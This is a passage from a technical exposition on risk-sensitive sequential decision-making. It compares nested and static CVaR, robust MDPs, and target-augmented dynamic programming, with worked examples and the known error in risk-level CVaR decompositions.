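Law invariance in this theorem means that a bet's value today cannot depend on when uncertainty about it is resolved. The value must be the same whether the result is learned tomorrow or next year. Beiglböck and colleagues consider this a strong requirement in a model that describes how information arrives. They replace it with adapted law invariance, which requires two returns to have the same value only if they have the same distribution and information about them arrives in the same way.

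With this weaker condition, and a continuity assumption on φ₀, they find that a relevant, time-consistent measure must have the form

φₜ(X) = ψₜ(distribution of φₜ₊₁(X), given the information at time t)

where each ψₜ is an ordinary law-invariant risk measure for a single step, and different steps can use different ones. The dynamic measure is coherent exactly when every ψₜ is. Coherent measures such as CVaR are therefore allowed again, provided that the agent applies them step by step to the next value instead of once to the final return. In general, ψₜ is the lowest of a set of weighted averages of CVaRs, as in Kusuoka's theorem.

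The price is that the value depends on how the news arrives. Take the earlier version of the lottery in which a fair coin first sends the player to a good state (a 0.9 chance of winning) or a bad one (0.3). At α = 0.75, the lottery is worth 80 in the good state and −40 in the bad one, and applying CVaR again to these values gives

(0.5 × (−40) + 0.25 × 80) / 0.75 = 0

If the player instead learns the result all at once, the same lottery is worth 20. A player who uses this measure would therefore pay up to 20 to avoid hearing the first piece of news. That is hard to justify for someone who cares only about the final total and cannot act on the news. Paying makes more sense for a bank whose supervisor recalculates its capital requirement at each date, since the bank would need 40 in capital as soon as it reached the bad state.

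The result also covers rewards that arrive at different times. Beiglböck and colleagues show that if a known payment one step ahead always counts at its discounted amount, the value of a stream of rewards depends only on the discounted total. We can therefore still treat the return of an MDP as a single random variable.

### What dynamic programming can optimise

The result of Marthe and colleagues from the previous section, which leaves only the mean and exponential utility, sets nearly the same limit based on what an algorithm can compute. Their idealised algorithm works backwards from the last step and stores the full distribution of the return for every state. In each state, it keeps the action whose distribution has the best summary and discards the others. A summary qualifies only if the resulting policy is optimal for that summary in every MDP.

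The coin example shows how the algorithm fails for CVaR. On tails, it compares 20 with 0, keeps the lottery and discards the option to decline. When it reaches the start, only the plan worth −73.3 is left. Storing the full distribution of the lottery does not help, because the algorithm has already discarded the better plan.

Continuity here means that a small average change in the quantiles changes the summary only a little. The worst case is not continuous because a tiny probability of a terrible outcome can change it completely. The theorem therefore does not cover it, although dynamic programming can optimise it. VaR is not continuous either, but Marthe and colleagues rule it out separately because it violates independence.

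Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. For example, one can compute the variance of the return by dynamic programming while also tracking the mean. For CVaR, Marthe and colleagues approximate each return distribution by N quantiles and bound the error by H²D/(2αN), where H is the number of steps and D is the range of a single reward. In their test on a 70-step chain with rewards of 0 or 1 and N = 1,000, the error grew with the square of the number of steps, as the bound predicts. The bound is loose, since at α = 0.1 it allows an error of 24.5 in a return between 0 and 70.

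These limits apply when the agent's choice depends only on the current state and the time. Marthe and colleagues note that an agent can optimise CVaR and other utilities if the state also includes the reward collected so far, but that this takes much more computation. They also note that this does not contradict their theorem.

### A policy is consistent relative to the measures that judge it

Shapiro and Li apply the term "time consistent", used so far for risk measures, to policies. A policy is time consistent if the rest of it is still optimal after every history, which depends on the conditional measures used to define "optimal". In the coin example, the plan to decline is time consistent if the agent judges the choice on tails by CVaR at α = 0.5, which gives the lottery a value of −20, but inconsistent if the agent uses α = 0.75.

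In November 2026 they showed how to construct conditional measures that make a given policy consistent. At each step, the measure scores each alternative by how much more it costs than the given policy, counting only outcomes in which the given policy costs no more than the alternative. The given policy therefore scores 0, and no alternative can score lower. The construction requires that no alternative is cheaper than the given policy in every outcome of the current step.

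However, the method can justify either plan in the coin example. It justifies declining by counting only the outcome in which the lottery loses, which gives playing a return of −50. It justifies playing by counting only the outcome in which the lottery wins, which gives declining a return of −100. The condition also excludes some sensible policies. For example, paying for maintenance now to avoid a breakdown later costs more in every outcome of the current step than skipping the maintenance.

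Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their measures depend on the given policy and are not law-invariant. Their result therefore gives no reason to prefer one policy over another, but it shows that consistency is demanding only if the conditional measures are fixed in advance.

### Commit, nest or change the measure

Using a coherent measure other than the mean or the worst case in a sequential problem requires a compromise. One option is to keep the static objective, which applies the measure once to the whole return, and to commit to the plan. In the coin example, the agent declines the lottery after tails even though a new calculation would favour it. This is reasonable when a program carries out a fixed policy and its designer cares about the total return. The agent then needs to remember more than its current state, because the best action after tails depends on what heads would have paid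 or, in other problems, on the rewards already collected.

Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026), in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, chose this option for a trading desk that hedges financial contracts. Of the risk preferences they consider, only the mean and the entropic measure have a Bellman equation that uses just the market's state and the desk's holdings. For CVaR, the equation must also include the profit made so far, because a desk can reach the same holdings after buying at very different prices. The paper therefore optimises the CVaR of the total profit directly, and its policy search came within 2 per cent of reference values computed by dynamic programming.

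Another option is a nested objective, which applies the measure at every step to the value of what follows and is time consistent by construction. In the example, the agent plans to play the lottery after tails, because that plan is worth −60 before the toss and planning to decline is worth −66.7. If tails comes up, the agent follows the plan. However, −60 is not the CVaR of the total, and it could change if the agent received the same information in different stages.

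An agent can use the entropic measure if it wants a consistent value that depends only on the distribution of the total. With β = 0.01, playing is better than declining both before the toss (−58.7 against −62.0) and after tails (12.8 against 0). However, the entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, so the agent's choices depend on the size of the stakes.

Commitment works only if something holds the agent to its plan. An agent that is free to decide again after tails will play the lottery, so the CVaR of its total return, measured before the toss, is −73.3 whatever it planned.

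## What happens when a coherent measure is applied at every step?

An agent with a nested objective works backwards from the end, treating each step's value as a sure amount when it values the step before. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed the theory for MDPs in 2010 and called these valuations Markov risk measures.

Time consistency alone allows a different one-step measure after every history, so an agent could become more cautious after a bad year. A Markov risk measure rules this out by requiring the value of the future to depend only on the current state. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, call the one-step measure a transition risk mapping, which takes as inputs the current state, the probabilities of the next states and their values. Because the current state is an input, a designer can use a smaller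 α in some states, for example when a robot is near people. If an agent should react to its past losses, the state must record them.

### The risk-averse Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the nested value of the return from state s under a fixed policy. As before, X = R₁ + γX₁, where X₁ is the return from the next step onwards. Once the agent has received R₁ and reached the next state s′, it values the return at

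φ₁(R₁ + γX₁) = R₁ + γφ₁(X₁) = R₁ + γV(s′)

As shown earlier, translation invariance takes out the known reward and positive homogeneity takes out the discount factor. The second equality is the Markov condition. Before the step, R₁ and the next state S₁ are both uncertain, so the agent applies the one-step measure φ to the result:

V(s) = φ( R₁ + γV(S₁) | S₀ = s )

If φ is the mean, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. The entropic measure with a fixed β does not satisfy the first equality because it is not homogeneous.

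Monotonicity lets the agent optimise its later choices first. A better plan from the next step onwards raises V(S₁) in some next states and lowers it in none, so it cannot lower φ(R₁ + γV(S₁)). The agent can therefore find the best value of every later state and then choose its current action:

V*(s) = max over actions a of φ( R₁ + γV*(S₁) | S₀ = s, action a )

The static objective has no such equation, because the best choice in one state can depend on what would have happened in another. *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* (2023) stresses that the derivation needs both time consistency and the Markov condition.

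The maximum is over single actions. Under the mean minus the lower semideviation, a coin toss between two actions can be worth more than either, as it was for the two policies worth 6.4 each. An agent that may randomise therefore needs a maximum over all mixtures of actions. Ruszczyński and Zhang consider deterministic policies, including those that use the whole history, and among these there is always an optimal one that depends only on the current state and the time.

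If the process never ends, the agent can start from any guess for V*, put it into the right-hand side of the equation and repeat with the result. This procedure, called value iteration, converges because of monotonicity and translation invariance. Suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most d in every state. Then R₁ + γV(S₁) is at most R₁ + γW(S₁) + γd in every outcome. By monotonicity the same holds for their values under φ, and translation invariance allows the constant γd to be moved outside φ. Swapping V and W gives the opposite bound. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, and all guesses approach the same solution.

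For example, suppose a player can play the earlier lottery at every step, with γ = 0.9. The lottery's CVaR at α = 0.75 is 20, so V* = 20 + 0.9V*, and therefore V* = 200. Starting from a guess of 0, value iteration is within about 1 of V* after 50 rounds.

These arguments do not use superadditivity, and VaR satisfies the other three axioms, so one can nest VaR and solve the resulting equation in the same way.

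### The worst-case reading

Superadditivity adds an interpretation. A coherent φ is the lowest mean over its risk envelope, so the equation becomes

V*(s) = max over actions a of min over q in U(s, a) of E_q[ R₁ + γV*(S₁) ]

where U(s, a) is the envelope for the transition from state s under action a. This is the Bellman equation of a robust MDP, in which a planner prepares for the worst transition probabilities in a given set.

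Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved the equivalence between the risk-sensitive and robust problems when the number of steps is fixed. For nested CVaR, the robust problem allows any transition probabilities q with q(s′) ≤ p(s′)/α, where p is the estimate. Both problems have the same value at the end and the same equation at each earlier step, so by induction they have the same values and the same best action in every state. Osogami notes that an iterated risk measure is hard to interpret from its definition alone, and that the robust version gives it a meaning. A planner who finds robust policies too cautious can also use the equivalence, because changing the risk measure changes the set of allowed models.

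CVaR ignores the best next states when α is small, so Osogami extends the result to weighted averages of CVaRs, which can still give those states some probability. Exponential utility also leads to a robust MDP, but with a penalty at every step proportional to the relative entropy between the chosen and estimated probabilities.

When rewards are random, Osogami perturbs the distribution of the reward separately from that of the next state, which amounts to φ(R₁) + φ(V(S₁)). By superadditivity, this is at most φ(R₁ + V(S₁)). For example, if R₁ and V(S₁) are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, then at α = 0.5 the separate version gives −2 and the joint version gives −1.

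Under the nested objective, the worst-case model can be chosen separately in each state. CVaR at level α allows each transition to become up to 1/α times as likely, so a path of T steps can become up to 1/αᵀ times as likely. The static CVaR limits the whole path to a factor of 1/α. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) describes the static CVaR as the expected cost under worst-case modelling errors with a given error budget. If the first step uses up this budget, the rest of that path cannot become any more likely, whereas the nested objective allows the full budget at every step.

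### Sets of models that fit together

Another approach starts from a set of models for the whole process. The previous section's condition requires this set to contain every combination of a permitted first step with permitted later steps. Artzner and colleagues call this condition stability by pasting. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, who studied people with several priors, called such sets rectangular in 2003. Frank Riedel used a matching condition for coherent measures in 2004.

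A simple example in the paper by Artzner and colleagues shows how pasting works. A fair coin is tossed twice, so HH, HT, TH and TT each have probability 1/4. CVaR at α = 0.75 allows each probability to rise to at most 1/3. One permitted model gives HH probability 0 and the other outcomes 1/3 each, and another does the same with TT. The pasted model uses the fair probabilities for the first toss. After heads, it follows the model that excludes HH, so the second toss must be tails. After tails, it follows the model that excludes TT, so the second toss must be heads. HT and TH then have probability 1/2 each, which is above the limit of 1/3.

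For example, a return that pays 100 if the two tosses match and 0 otherwise has a static CVaR of 33.3, but its mean under the pasted model is 0. A robust MDP with a separate set of transition probabilities for each state always passes the test, because it already includes every combination of those probabilities.

### The price of caution at every step

Suppose an agent makes 100 fair bets, each of which wins or loses 1. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of a single bet is −1. Since the bets are independent, translation invariance implies that the nested CVaR is the sum of the single-bet values, −100. This equals the worst possible outcome, losing every bet, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The static CVaR of the total winnings is about −7.96.

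The robust interpretation explains this result. At α = 0.5, the worst model can double the probability of a loss at each step, so every bet loses for certain. Under the static measure, the worst model can at most double the probability of any sequence of 100 results.

Nesting also removes the advantage of repeating a good bet. At α = 0.5, ten plays of the lottery have a static value of about 219 but a nested value of −200, so an agent with the nested objective refuses the series.

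Without discounting, the effect can be unlimited. A repair that costs 1 per day and ends after each day with probability 0.1 has a mean return of −10. With CVaR at α = 0.95, the worst-case probability of another day rises from 0.9 to 0.9/0.95, and the nested value is −19. At α = 0.9 this probability reaches 1, so in the worst case the repair never ends and the nested value is −∞, although the static CVaR is −11. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) gives conditions under which the nested value stays finite.

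### Nesting is not always more cautious

The nested value is not always a lower bound on the static one, even for CVaR. These examples fit the common belief that it is, because nesting compounds caution. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012) report in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* that managers they spoke to also expected nested measures to be "overly conservative".

Suppose a process moves to one of two equally likely states. The first pays −50 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and the second pays −100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the CVaR is −50 in the first state and 0.1 × (−100) / 0.5 = −20 in the second. Applying CVaR again to these two equally likely values gives the lower one, so the nested value is −50.

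The overall probability of losing 100 is 0.05, and that of losing 50 is 0.45. Together they make up exactly the worst half, so the static value is

(0.05 × (−100) + 0.45 × (−50)) / 0.5 = −55

The static measure is more cautious here because it can put weight on the rare loss of 100 without putting any on the good outcomes in the second state. The nested measure reduces the second state to a single value, −20, which is much better than the value of the first state.

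Artzner and colleagues had published a similar case for α = 0.01. A fair coin leads to one of two states. In the first state, the return is 10 with probability 0.974, 2.5 with probability 0.02 and 0 with probability 0.006. In the second, it is 10 with probability 0.991 and 0 with probability 0.009. The CVaR is 1 in both states, so the nested value is 1, but the static CVaR is 0.625.

Iancu and colleagues give a pair of examples that disagree in opposite directions. In both, there are 16 equally likely outcomes in four groups of four, and the agent learns the group first. With α = 0.75 and a prize of 10:

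- The first return loses 1 in 12 outcomes and wins the prize in the other four, which are split between two groups. The static value is −1 and the nested value is 0.22, so only the static measure rejects it.
- The second return loses 1 in nine outcomes, three in each of three groups, and wins the prize in the other seven. The static value is 1.75 and the nested value is −1, so only the nested measure rejects it.

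### Bounds that do hold

Some combinations do give reliable bounds. The table shows several for the two-state example, where the static value is −55. The last column gives the relation that holds for every return in a two-step problem.

| Measure at the start | Measure in each state | Value | Compared with static CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | CVaR at 0.5 | −35 | never lower |
| CVaR at 0.71 | CVaR at 0.71 | −39.5 | never lower |
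| CVaR at 0.5 | Mean | −45 | never lower |
| CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.5 | −50 | can be higher or lower |
| Worst case | CVaR at 0.5 | −50 | can be higher or lower |
| CVaR at 0.5 | Worst case | −100 | never higher |

Iancu and colleagues prove that the results for the mean and the worst case hold for all spectral measures. The worst case has to be applied in the last step to guarantee a lower value, because if it is applied only at the start, the CVaR in each state may already have averaged a rare disaster with milder outcomes.

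For CVaR, they show that the nested value is never below the static one if the levels used at the successive steps multiply to at least α. No path can then become more than 1/α times as likely, so the nested envelope lies inside the static one. The levels of 0.71 in the table are √0.5, rounded. For 100 steps and α = 0.5, equal levels would have to be about 0.993 each, which would give the 100 fair bets a nested value of −0.70. This is a valid upper bound on the static value of −7.96, but it is very close to the mean of 0.

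The best lower bound comes from adding every pasted model to the static envelope. Iancu and colleagues prove that the result is the highest time-consistent coherent measure that never exceeds the static one. For CVaR, it is again a nested CVaR, but its level depends on the probability P of reaching the current point:

level = (P − (1 − α)) / P, or the worst case if P ≤ 1 − α

This level is the smallest share of the outcomes at that point that can belong to the worst α fraction overall. In the previous section's coin example, α = 0.75 and tails has probability 0.5, so the level on tails is 0.5. When heads pays −100, this is the effective α on tails, and the bound equals the static value of the plan to play, −73.3. When heads pays 200, the bound is 53.3, below the static value of 93.3.

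Since P shrinks as the process continues, the measure becomes more cautious and eventually depends only on the worst case. For the 100 fair bets at α = 0.5, this happens after the first toss, so the best lower bound is −100, the same as for simple nesting. Any time-consistent coherent measure that never exceeds the static CVaR must give these bets the value −100.

Iancu and colleagues also measure how much the nested and static values can differ when a return consists only of losses. If the agent uses the same α at each of T steps, the nested capital requirement can be up to 1/αᵀ⁻¹ times the static one. A return that loses 1 only if 100 fair coins all land tails reaches this limit at α = 0.5, with a nested value of −1 and a static value of −1/2⁹⁹. For general spectral measures, finding the largest possible ratio is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

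### The same distribution, different values

A nested value depends on when the agent learns each part of the outcome, so the return's distribution alone does not determine it. In the two-state example, the value is −55 if the agent learns the result all at once and −50 if it learns the state first. If it first learns whether there is any loss, the value is −60, because the CVaR given a loss is (0.1 × (−100) + 0.4 × (−50)) / 0.5 = −60. The final returns have the same distribution in all three cases, so one cannot compute the nested value from a sample of them, however large.

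The length of a time step therefore matters too. For the 100 fair bets at α = 0.5, the value is −7.96 if the agent observes only the final total, −24.6 if it observes the result after every ten bets, and −100 if it observes every result. A designer who changes a model from weekly to daily steps and keeps the same α makes the agent more cautious, although the business is the same. Adjusting α to the length of a step helps only partly. A level of about 0.926 per bet reproduces the static value of −7.96 for 100 bets, but for 400 bets it gives −31.8, whereas the static value is about −15.9.

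Iancu and colleagues acknowledge that the static measure is easier to set and explain. A nested measure needs a one-step measure for every future point, and even if these are all the same, the overall value has no simple relation to them. Apart from the earlier case of a bank whose supervisor recalculates its capital requirement, nesting is easiest to justify when the agent doubts each transition probability separately.

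### Learning from experience

An agent that learns by trial and error does not know the transition probabilities. It can still estimate the mean from single observed transitions, because R₁ + γV(s′) is correct on average. This fails for a general φ, which depends nonlinearly on the probabilities. Each play of the lottery gives −50 or 100, and the CVaR of a single result is the result itself, so averaging over many plays gives the mean of 40 instead of the CVaR.

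Ruszczyński and Zhang describe a way around this for CVaR, using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The agent chooses a number z along with its action, and z − (1/α) · max(0, z − V(s′)) is correct on average for that z. The agent learns the best z the same way it learns the best action.

Their main proposal is to change the measure. The agent draws a small batch of N next states from the same state and action, applies a coherent measure to the batch, and defines the risk-adjusted value as the average over all possible batches. This average is itself a coherent measure, and every batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. With the worst case as the batch measure and N = 2, the result is the mean of the worse of two draws, which gave the lottery a value of 4. Averaging that value equally with the ordinary mean gives 22. The method needs a simulator that can restart from the same state, because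 a real shopkeeper cannot repeat a week from the same starting point.

For problems with too many states for a table, they assume that the risk of each state and action is a weighted average of d unknown coherent measures, with known weights called features. They then bound the regret, which is the total shortfall from the optimal policy over K practice runs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to

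d^(3/2) · H · N^(H−1) · √K

where H is the number of steps. The average regret per run therefore shrinks towards 0, but the bound doubles with every extra step even for N = 2. One can see why such a factor might arise. The error in the worst of N estimated values can be as large as the sum of the N errors, so an error at the last step may grow N-fold at each earlier one. The bound is a guarantee, and actual learning may be faster. Ruszczyński and Zhang tested the method on an assignment problem with a known solution and on a short bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards.

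### Tasks that never end

In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Juan Sebastian Rojas and Chi-Guhn Lee argue that neither static nor nested measures suit agents that are supposed to keep learning indefinitely while their surroundings change. They require that such an agent can assess risk with finite memory, and that new observations never stop influencing its assessments and behaviour. A static measure of an endless return would need unlimited memory, while one with a fixed end date ignores everything after that date. A nested measure relies on time consistency at all future times, which they take to mean that new observations cannot change which of two prospects is riskier.

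Time consistency allows values to change with the news, which weakens the objection to nested measures. In the coin example, the nested value of the plan to play rises from −60 to 20 when the coin lands tails, and an agent can act differently in every new state. The mean is also a nested measure, so the same objection would rule out the expected discounted return that most reinforcement learning uses. The real difficulty arises when the environment changes in ways that the agent's model did not include. The agent then has to revise its probabilities and may reverse earlier rankings, whatever its objective.

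Rojas and Lee propose a class of risk measures for long-run behaviour, called ergodic risk measures, and illustrate it with CVaR in average-reward MDPs. These measures do not compound over a sequence of future valuations, so caution does not grow with the number of steps.

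## How can the risk of the whole return be optimised exactly?

A Bellman equation on the state alone cannot optimise the CVaR of the total return. An agent can find the exact optimum if it also tracks the amount it still needs to reach a fixed target. A popular alternative tracks the current risk level instead, but it can produce a suboptimal policy.

### Turning CVaR into a target

The method starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, here with b for the number to be chosen:

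CVaR(X) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · E[max(0, b − X)] }

We can read b as a target and max(0, b − X) as the shortfall, the amount by which the return X falls below the target. As before, the VaR is an optimal choice of b.

For a fixed b, the mean shortfall is an ordinary expectation, which dynamic programming can handle. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), used this to solve the problem for costs. In terms of returns, the best CVaR is a maximum over policies of a maximum over targets, and two maxima can be taken in either order:

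max over π of CVaR(X) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · min over π of E[max(0, b − X)] }

Let W(s, b) be the smallest mean shortfall that any policy can achieve from state s with target b. After the first reward R₁, the rest of the return has to supply b − R₁. Since X = R₁ + γX₁,

b − X = γ · ( (b − R₁)/γ − X₁ )

The agent then faces the same problem again, with the target (b − R₁)/γ. This gives a Bellman equation on the augmented state (s, b):

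W(s, b) = min over actions a of E[ γ · W(S₁, (b − R₁)/γ) | S₀ = s, action a ]

After the last step, W is max(0, b). One computes W backwards from there, searches for the best starting target, then follows the minimising actions, updating the target after every reward. Bäuerle and Ott prove that no policy does better by using the rest of the history.

In the earlier coin example, the agent loses 100 on heads and chooses on tails between 0 and the lottery. At α = 0.75 the best target is 0. On tails, declining has a shortfall of 0 and the lottery has a mean shortfall of 0.4 × 50 = 20, so the agent declines, as it planned. If heads pays 200 instead, the best target is 200. Declining then falls short by 200 and the lottery by 160 on average, so the agent plays. The target therefore contains information about heads that is missing from the state on tails. Bäuerle and Ott point out that someone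 who fixes the target b instead of α has time-consistent preferences, because the rest of the plan stays optimal for the updated target.

The agent's attitude to risk can change during an episode. If the target b is higher than any return X still possible, the shortfall is b − X in every outcome, so minimising its mean is the same as maximising the mean return. If every possible return meets the target, all policies have a shortfall of 0, and a designer may want to choose between them by mean return.

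### A gambler with five bets

Bäuerle and Ott illustrate the method with a gambler who starts with 5 units of money and plays five games, each won with probability 0.8. Before each game, the gambler bets any whole number of units up to the current capital. Betting everything each time maximises the mean, and the gambler then ends with 160 units with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 and with nothing otherwise. This policy is also optimal for CVaR at α = 0.877, but at α = 0.025 the best policy is never to bet.

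The table gives the CVaR of the final capital for four of their policies, estimated from 100,000 simulated runs of each.

| Policy optimal for | CVaR at α = 0.877 | at 0.508 | at 0.124 | at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.877 | 36.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 0.508 | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 0.124 | 6.82 | 6.68 | 5.70 | 2.16 |
| α = 0.025 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each policy is the best of the four at its own level, and the price of using the wrong one can be large.

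For a single policy, the expression in the formula is concave in b. But the best policy changes with b, and the maximum of several concave functions need not be concave, so a search over b that only moves uphill can stop at the wrong target. Bäuerle and Ott show that the value changes by at most (1 + α)/α for each unit of b, so a fine enough grid finds the maximum to any accuracy. The extra dimension of the state is a larger computational burden than this search, as Smith and Chapman found with their heater and stormwater tanks.

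### Spectral measures

The same argument works for a weighted average of CVaRs. Suppose the measure gives weight wᵢ to the CVaR at level αᵢ. Each level has its own target bᵢ, and for fixed targets the agent maximises the expected value of

u(X) = −Σ (wᵢ/αᵢ) · max(0, bᵢ − X)

This is a concave utility function with a kink at each target. The outer search then covers all the targets together, which soon requires a lot of computation if there are many.

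With discounting, each step divides every remaining target by γ, so the distances between targets grow and the agent can no longer track them all with one number. It can instead track the discounted reward so far and the current discount factor γᵗ. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, attribute this approach to Bäuerle and Glauner (2021). A mixture of the mean and a single CVaR needs only one target, because the mean adds no kink.

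### Carrying the risk level instead

A target has the units of the return, so its range and a suitable grid depend on the problem. In 2015 Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed using the current risk level as the extra number instead. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid suits every problem. They also expected a single computation to give the optimal policy for every starting level.

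The proposal builds on a formula by Pflug and Pichler that splits CVaR by the next state. If the next state is s with probability p(s), then

CVaR_α(X) = min over q of Σ q(s) · CVaR_{y(s)}(X | s), where y(s) = α · q(s)/p(s)

Here q ranges over the probability distributions with q(s) ≤ p(s)/α. The level y(s) is the share of the outcomes in state s that belong to the worst α fraction overall. In the coin example where heads pays −100, the minimising q gives tails a probability of 1/3, so the level on tails is 0.75 × (1/3)/0.5 = 0.5, which is the effective level found earlier.

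The formula is correct for any fixed policy whose actions do not depend on q. To optimise the policy, Chow and colleagues moved the choice of action inside the minimum. For each q, the agent takes the best action in state s for the level y(s), and the minimum over q comes afterwards.

Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that this step is wrong, using a single-decision example. The agent starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In s₁ it can play the lottery or take 0, and in s₂ it receives 10. The objective is CVaR at α = 0.5.

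If the agent plays the lottery in s₁, it loses 50 with probability 0.2, receives 10 with probability 0.5 and wins 100 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. If it takes 0 instead, the worst half of the outcomes are those in s₁, so the CVaR is 0. Randomising between the two actions never gives a higher CVaR than the better action alone, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

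Since α and both starting probabilities are 0.5, the level in s₁ equals q(s₁). The table shows the sum in the formula for several values of q(s₁).

| q(s₁), also the level in s₁ | Lottery in s₁ | 0 in s₁ | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The true CVaRs are the lowest values in the lottery column and the next column, −14 and 0, and the better of them is 0. Moving the choice of action inside the minimum gives 4, the lowest value in the last column, which no policy achieves.

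The error comes from swapping a maximum and a minimum. The correct order is to choose an action first and then find the q that is worst for it. In the swapped order, the action can depend on q, so the agent takes 0 when q(s₁) is below 0.6 and plays the lottery when it is above. The result is therefore never lower than the correct value. The calculation above uses no grid of risk levels, so a finer grid does not remove the error.

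The swapped calculation does not determine a good action either. At level 0.6, the lottery and the sure 0 are both worth 0. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of the lottery gets a CVaR of −14.

The target method gives the right answer. With a target of 10, the shortfall in s₁ is 10 if the agent takes 0, and 0.4 × 60 = 24 on average if it plays. The shortfall in s₂ is 0. Taking 0 therefore gives a mean shortfall of 5 and a value of 10 − 5/0.5 = 0. Any target from 0 to 10 gives the same value, and any other target gives less. The method avoids this kind of error because it maximises over both policies and targets.

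### Which algorithms the error affected

Hau and colleagues list several papers besides the original that relied on the swap. Stanko and Macek (2019) built a faster version. Chapman and colleagues (2019) applied it to the safety of control systems, and Rigter and colleagues (2021) to MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. Ding and Feinberg (2022) also claimed that it was optimal, and Jin and colleagues (2019) used it to plan the motion of automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues suspect that the mistake went unnoticed because the formula is valid for evaluating a fixed policy. Methods that track the accumulated reward are unaffected.

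A similar formula for entropic value-at-risk, which Ni and Lai proposed in 2022, fails even for a fixed policy. The envelope of this measure limits the total relative entropy, which is the relative entropy of the first step plus the expected relative entropy of the later steps. The worst case can divide this limit between the first step and the later steps in any way, but Ni and Lai's formula allows only one division for each q, so its minimum can be too high.

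In the version of the lottery where a fair coin first leads to a good state (a 0.9 chance of winning) or a bad one (0.3), the entropic value-at-risk at α = 0.75 is −15.9, but Ni and Lai's formula gives about −10.3. Hau and colleagues prove a correct formula, which minimises over every division of the limit. It works only for evaluating a policy, because optimising a policy raises the same problem with the maximum and minimum as it does for CVaR.

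VaR avoids this problem. Its value is at least c if the probability of a return below c is at most α. The agent can treat α as the allowed probability of failure and divide it among the next states, giving each state s its own allowed probability y(s), as long as the average of y(s) under p is at most α. The agent chooses both the division and the action by maximising, so the order of the two choices does not matter.

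In the same example at α = 0.3, the agent can guarantee a VaR of 10 by playing the lottery in s₁. The lottery needs an allowance of 0.4 and s₂ needs none because it always pays 10, so the average is 0.2, which is below α. Taking 0 in s₁ would need an allowance of 1, and the average of 0.5 would exceed α. Li and colleagues had already published a method of this kind, and Hau and colleagues corrected some details, such as which quantile it optimises when there is more than one.

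Other coherent measures present the same difficulty as CVaR because they also take a minimum over a risk envelope. For spectral measures, the difficulty can be avoided by using targets. A general law-invariant coherent measure is the minimum of several spectral measures, and this minimum is again taken after the policy is chosen, so the difficulty remains.

### Why one policy cannot serve every risk level

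Hau and colleagues showed that the method fails, and Mathieu Godbout and Audrey Durand explained why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. They study policies that choose actions based on the state and the current risk level. They prove that the value the recursion assigns to such a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR. The two are equal only if some assignment of risk levels to all the histories both reproduces the true worst case and leads the policy to take the actions it actually took.

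In the example above, suppose the policy takes 0 in s₁ at levels up to 0.6 and plays the lottery at higher levels. Starting from α = 0.5, the recursion gives s₁ a level of 0.6, so the agent takes 0. The true worst case for this agent puts all the probability on s₁, which requires a level of 1, but at that level the policy would play the lottery. The recursion therefore never evaluates taking 0 in s₁ under its true worst case, and it gives 4 instead of 0.

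A policy that takes 0 at every level behaves the same way from this start, and the recursion gives it the correct value of 0. Godbout and Durand observe that if several policies lead to the same behaviour and at least one of them has a correct value, the lowest of their values is correct. They leave open whether such a policy always exists, and how to recognise an error without first computing the true worst case.

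They also prove that a single policy that is optimal for all starting levels does not always exist. The two-state example shows this. At α = 0.3, the agent should take 0 in s₁, because this gives a CVaR of 0 and the lottery gives −30. The worst 30 per cent of outcomes then all lie in s₁, so the level in s₁ is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. At α = 0.8, the agent should play, because the lottery gives 6.25 and taking 0 gives 3.75. The worst 80 per cent then consist of the lottery's losses (probability 0.2), all of s₂ (0.5) and part of the wins (0.1), so the level in s₁ is (0.2 + 0.1)/0.5 = 0.6. A single policy would therefore have to take different actions in s₁ at the same level of 0.6.

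Godbout and Durand give an example with three actions in one state. Starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in that state, but each requires a different action. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting level of interest.

Tracking a target avoids this conflict. The best target is 0 for α = 0.3 and 100 for α = 0.8, so the agent reaches s₁ in two different augmented states. With a target of 0, taking 0 is optimal because it leaves no shortfall. With a target of 100, the lottery is better because it falls short by 0.4 × 150 = 60 on average, while taking 0 falls short by 100. The risk level α affects only the choice of starting target, so a single table of W covers all risk levels.

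### Spreading the reward over the steps

Bäuerle and Ott's equation is awkward for learning algorithms because it has no reward at each step, only a shortfall at the end. If the process never ends, there is no last step to work backwards from, and W(s, b) = 0 for all states and targets also satisfies the equation, so value iteration that starts from 0 stays at 0. Bäuerle and Ott avoid this by considering only functions that meet certain conditions, such as W growing at the same rate as b once the target is too high to reach. A neural network or a table of arbitrary starting values would not usually meet these conditions.

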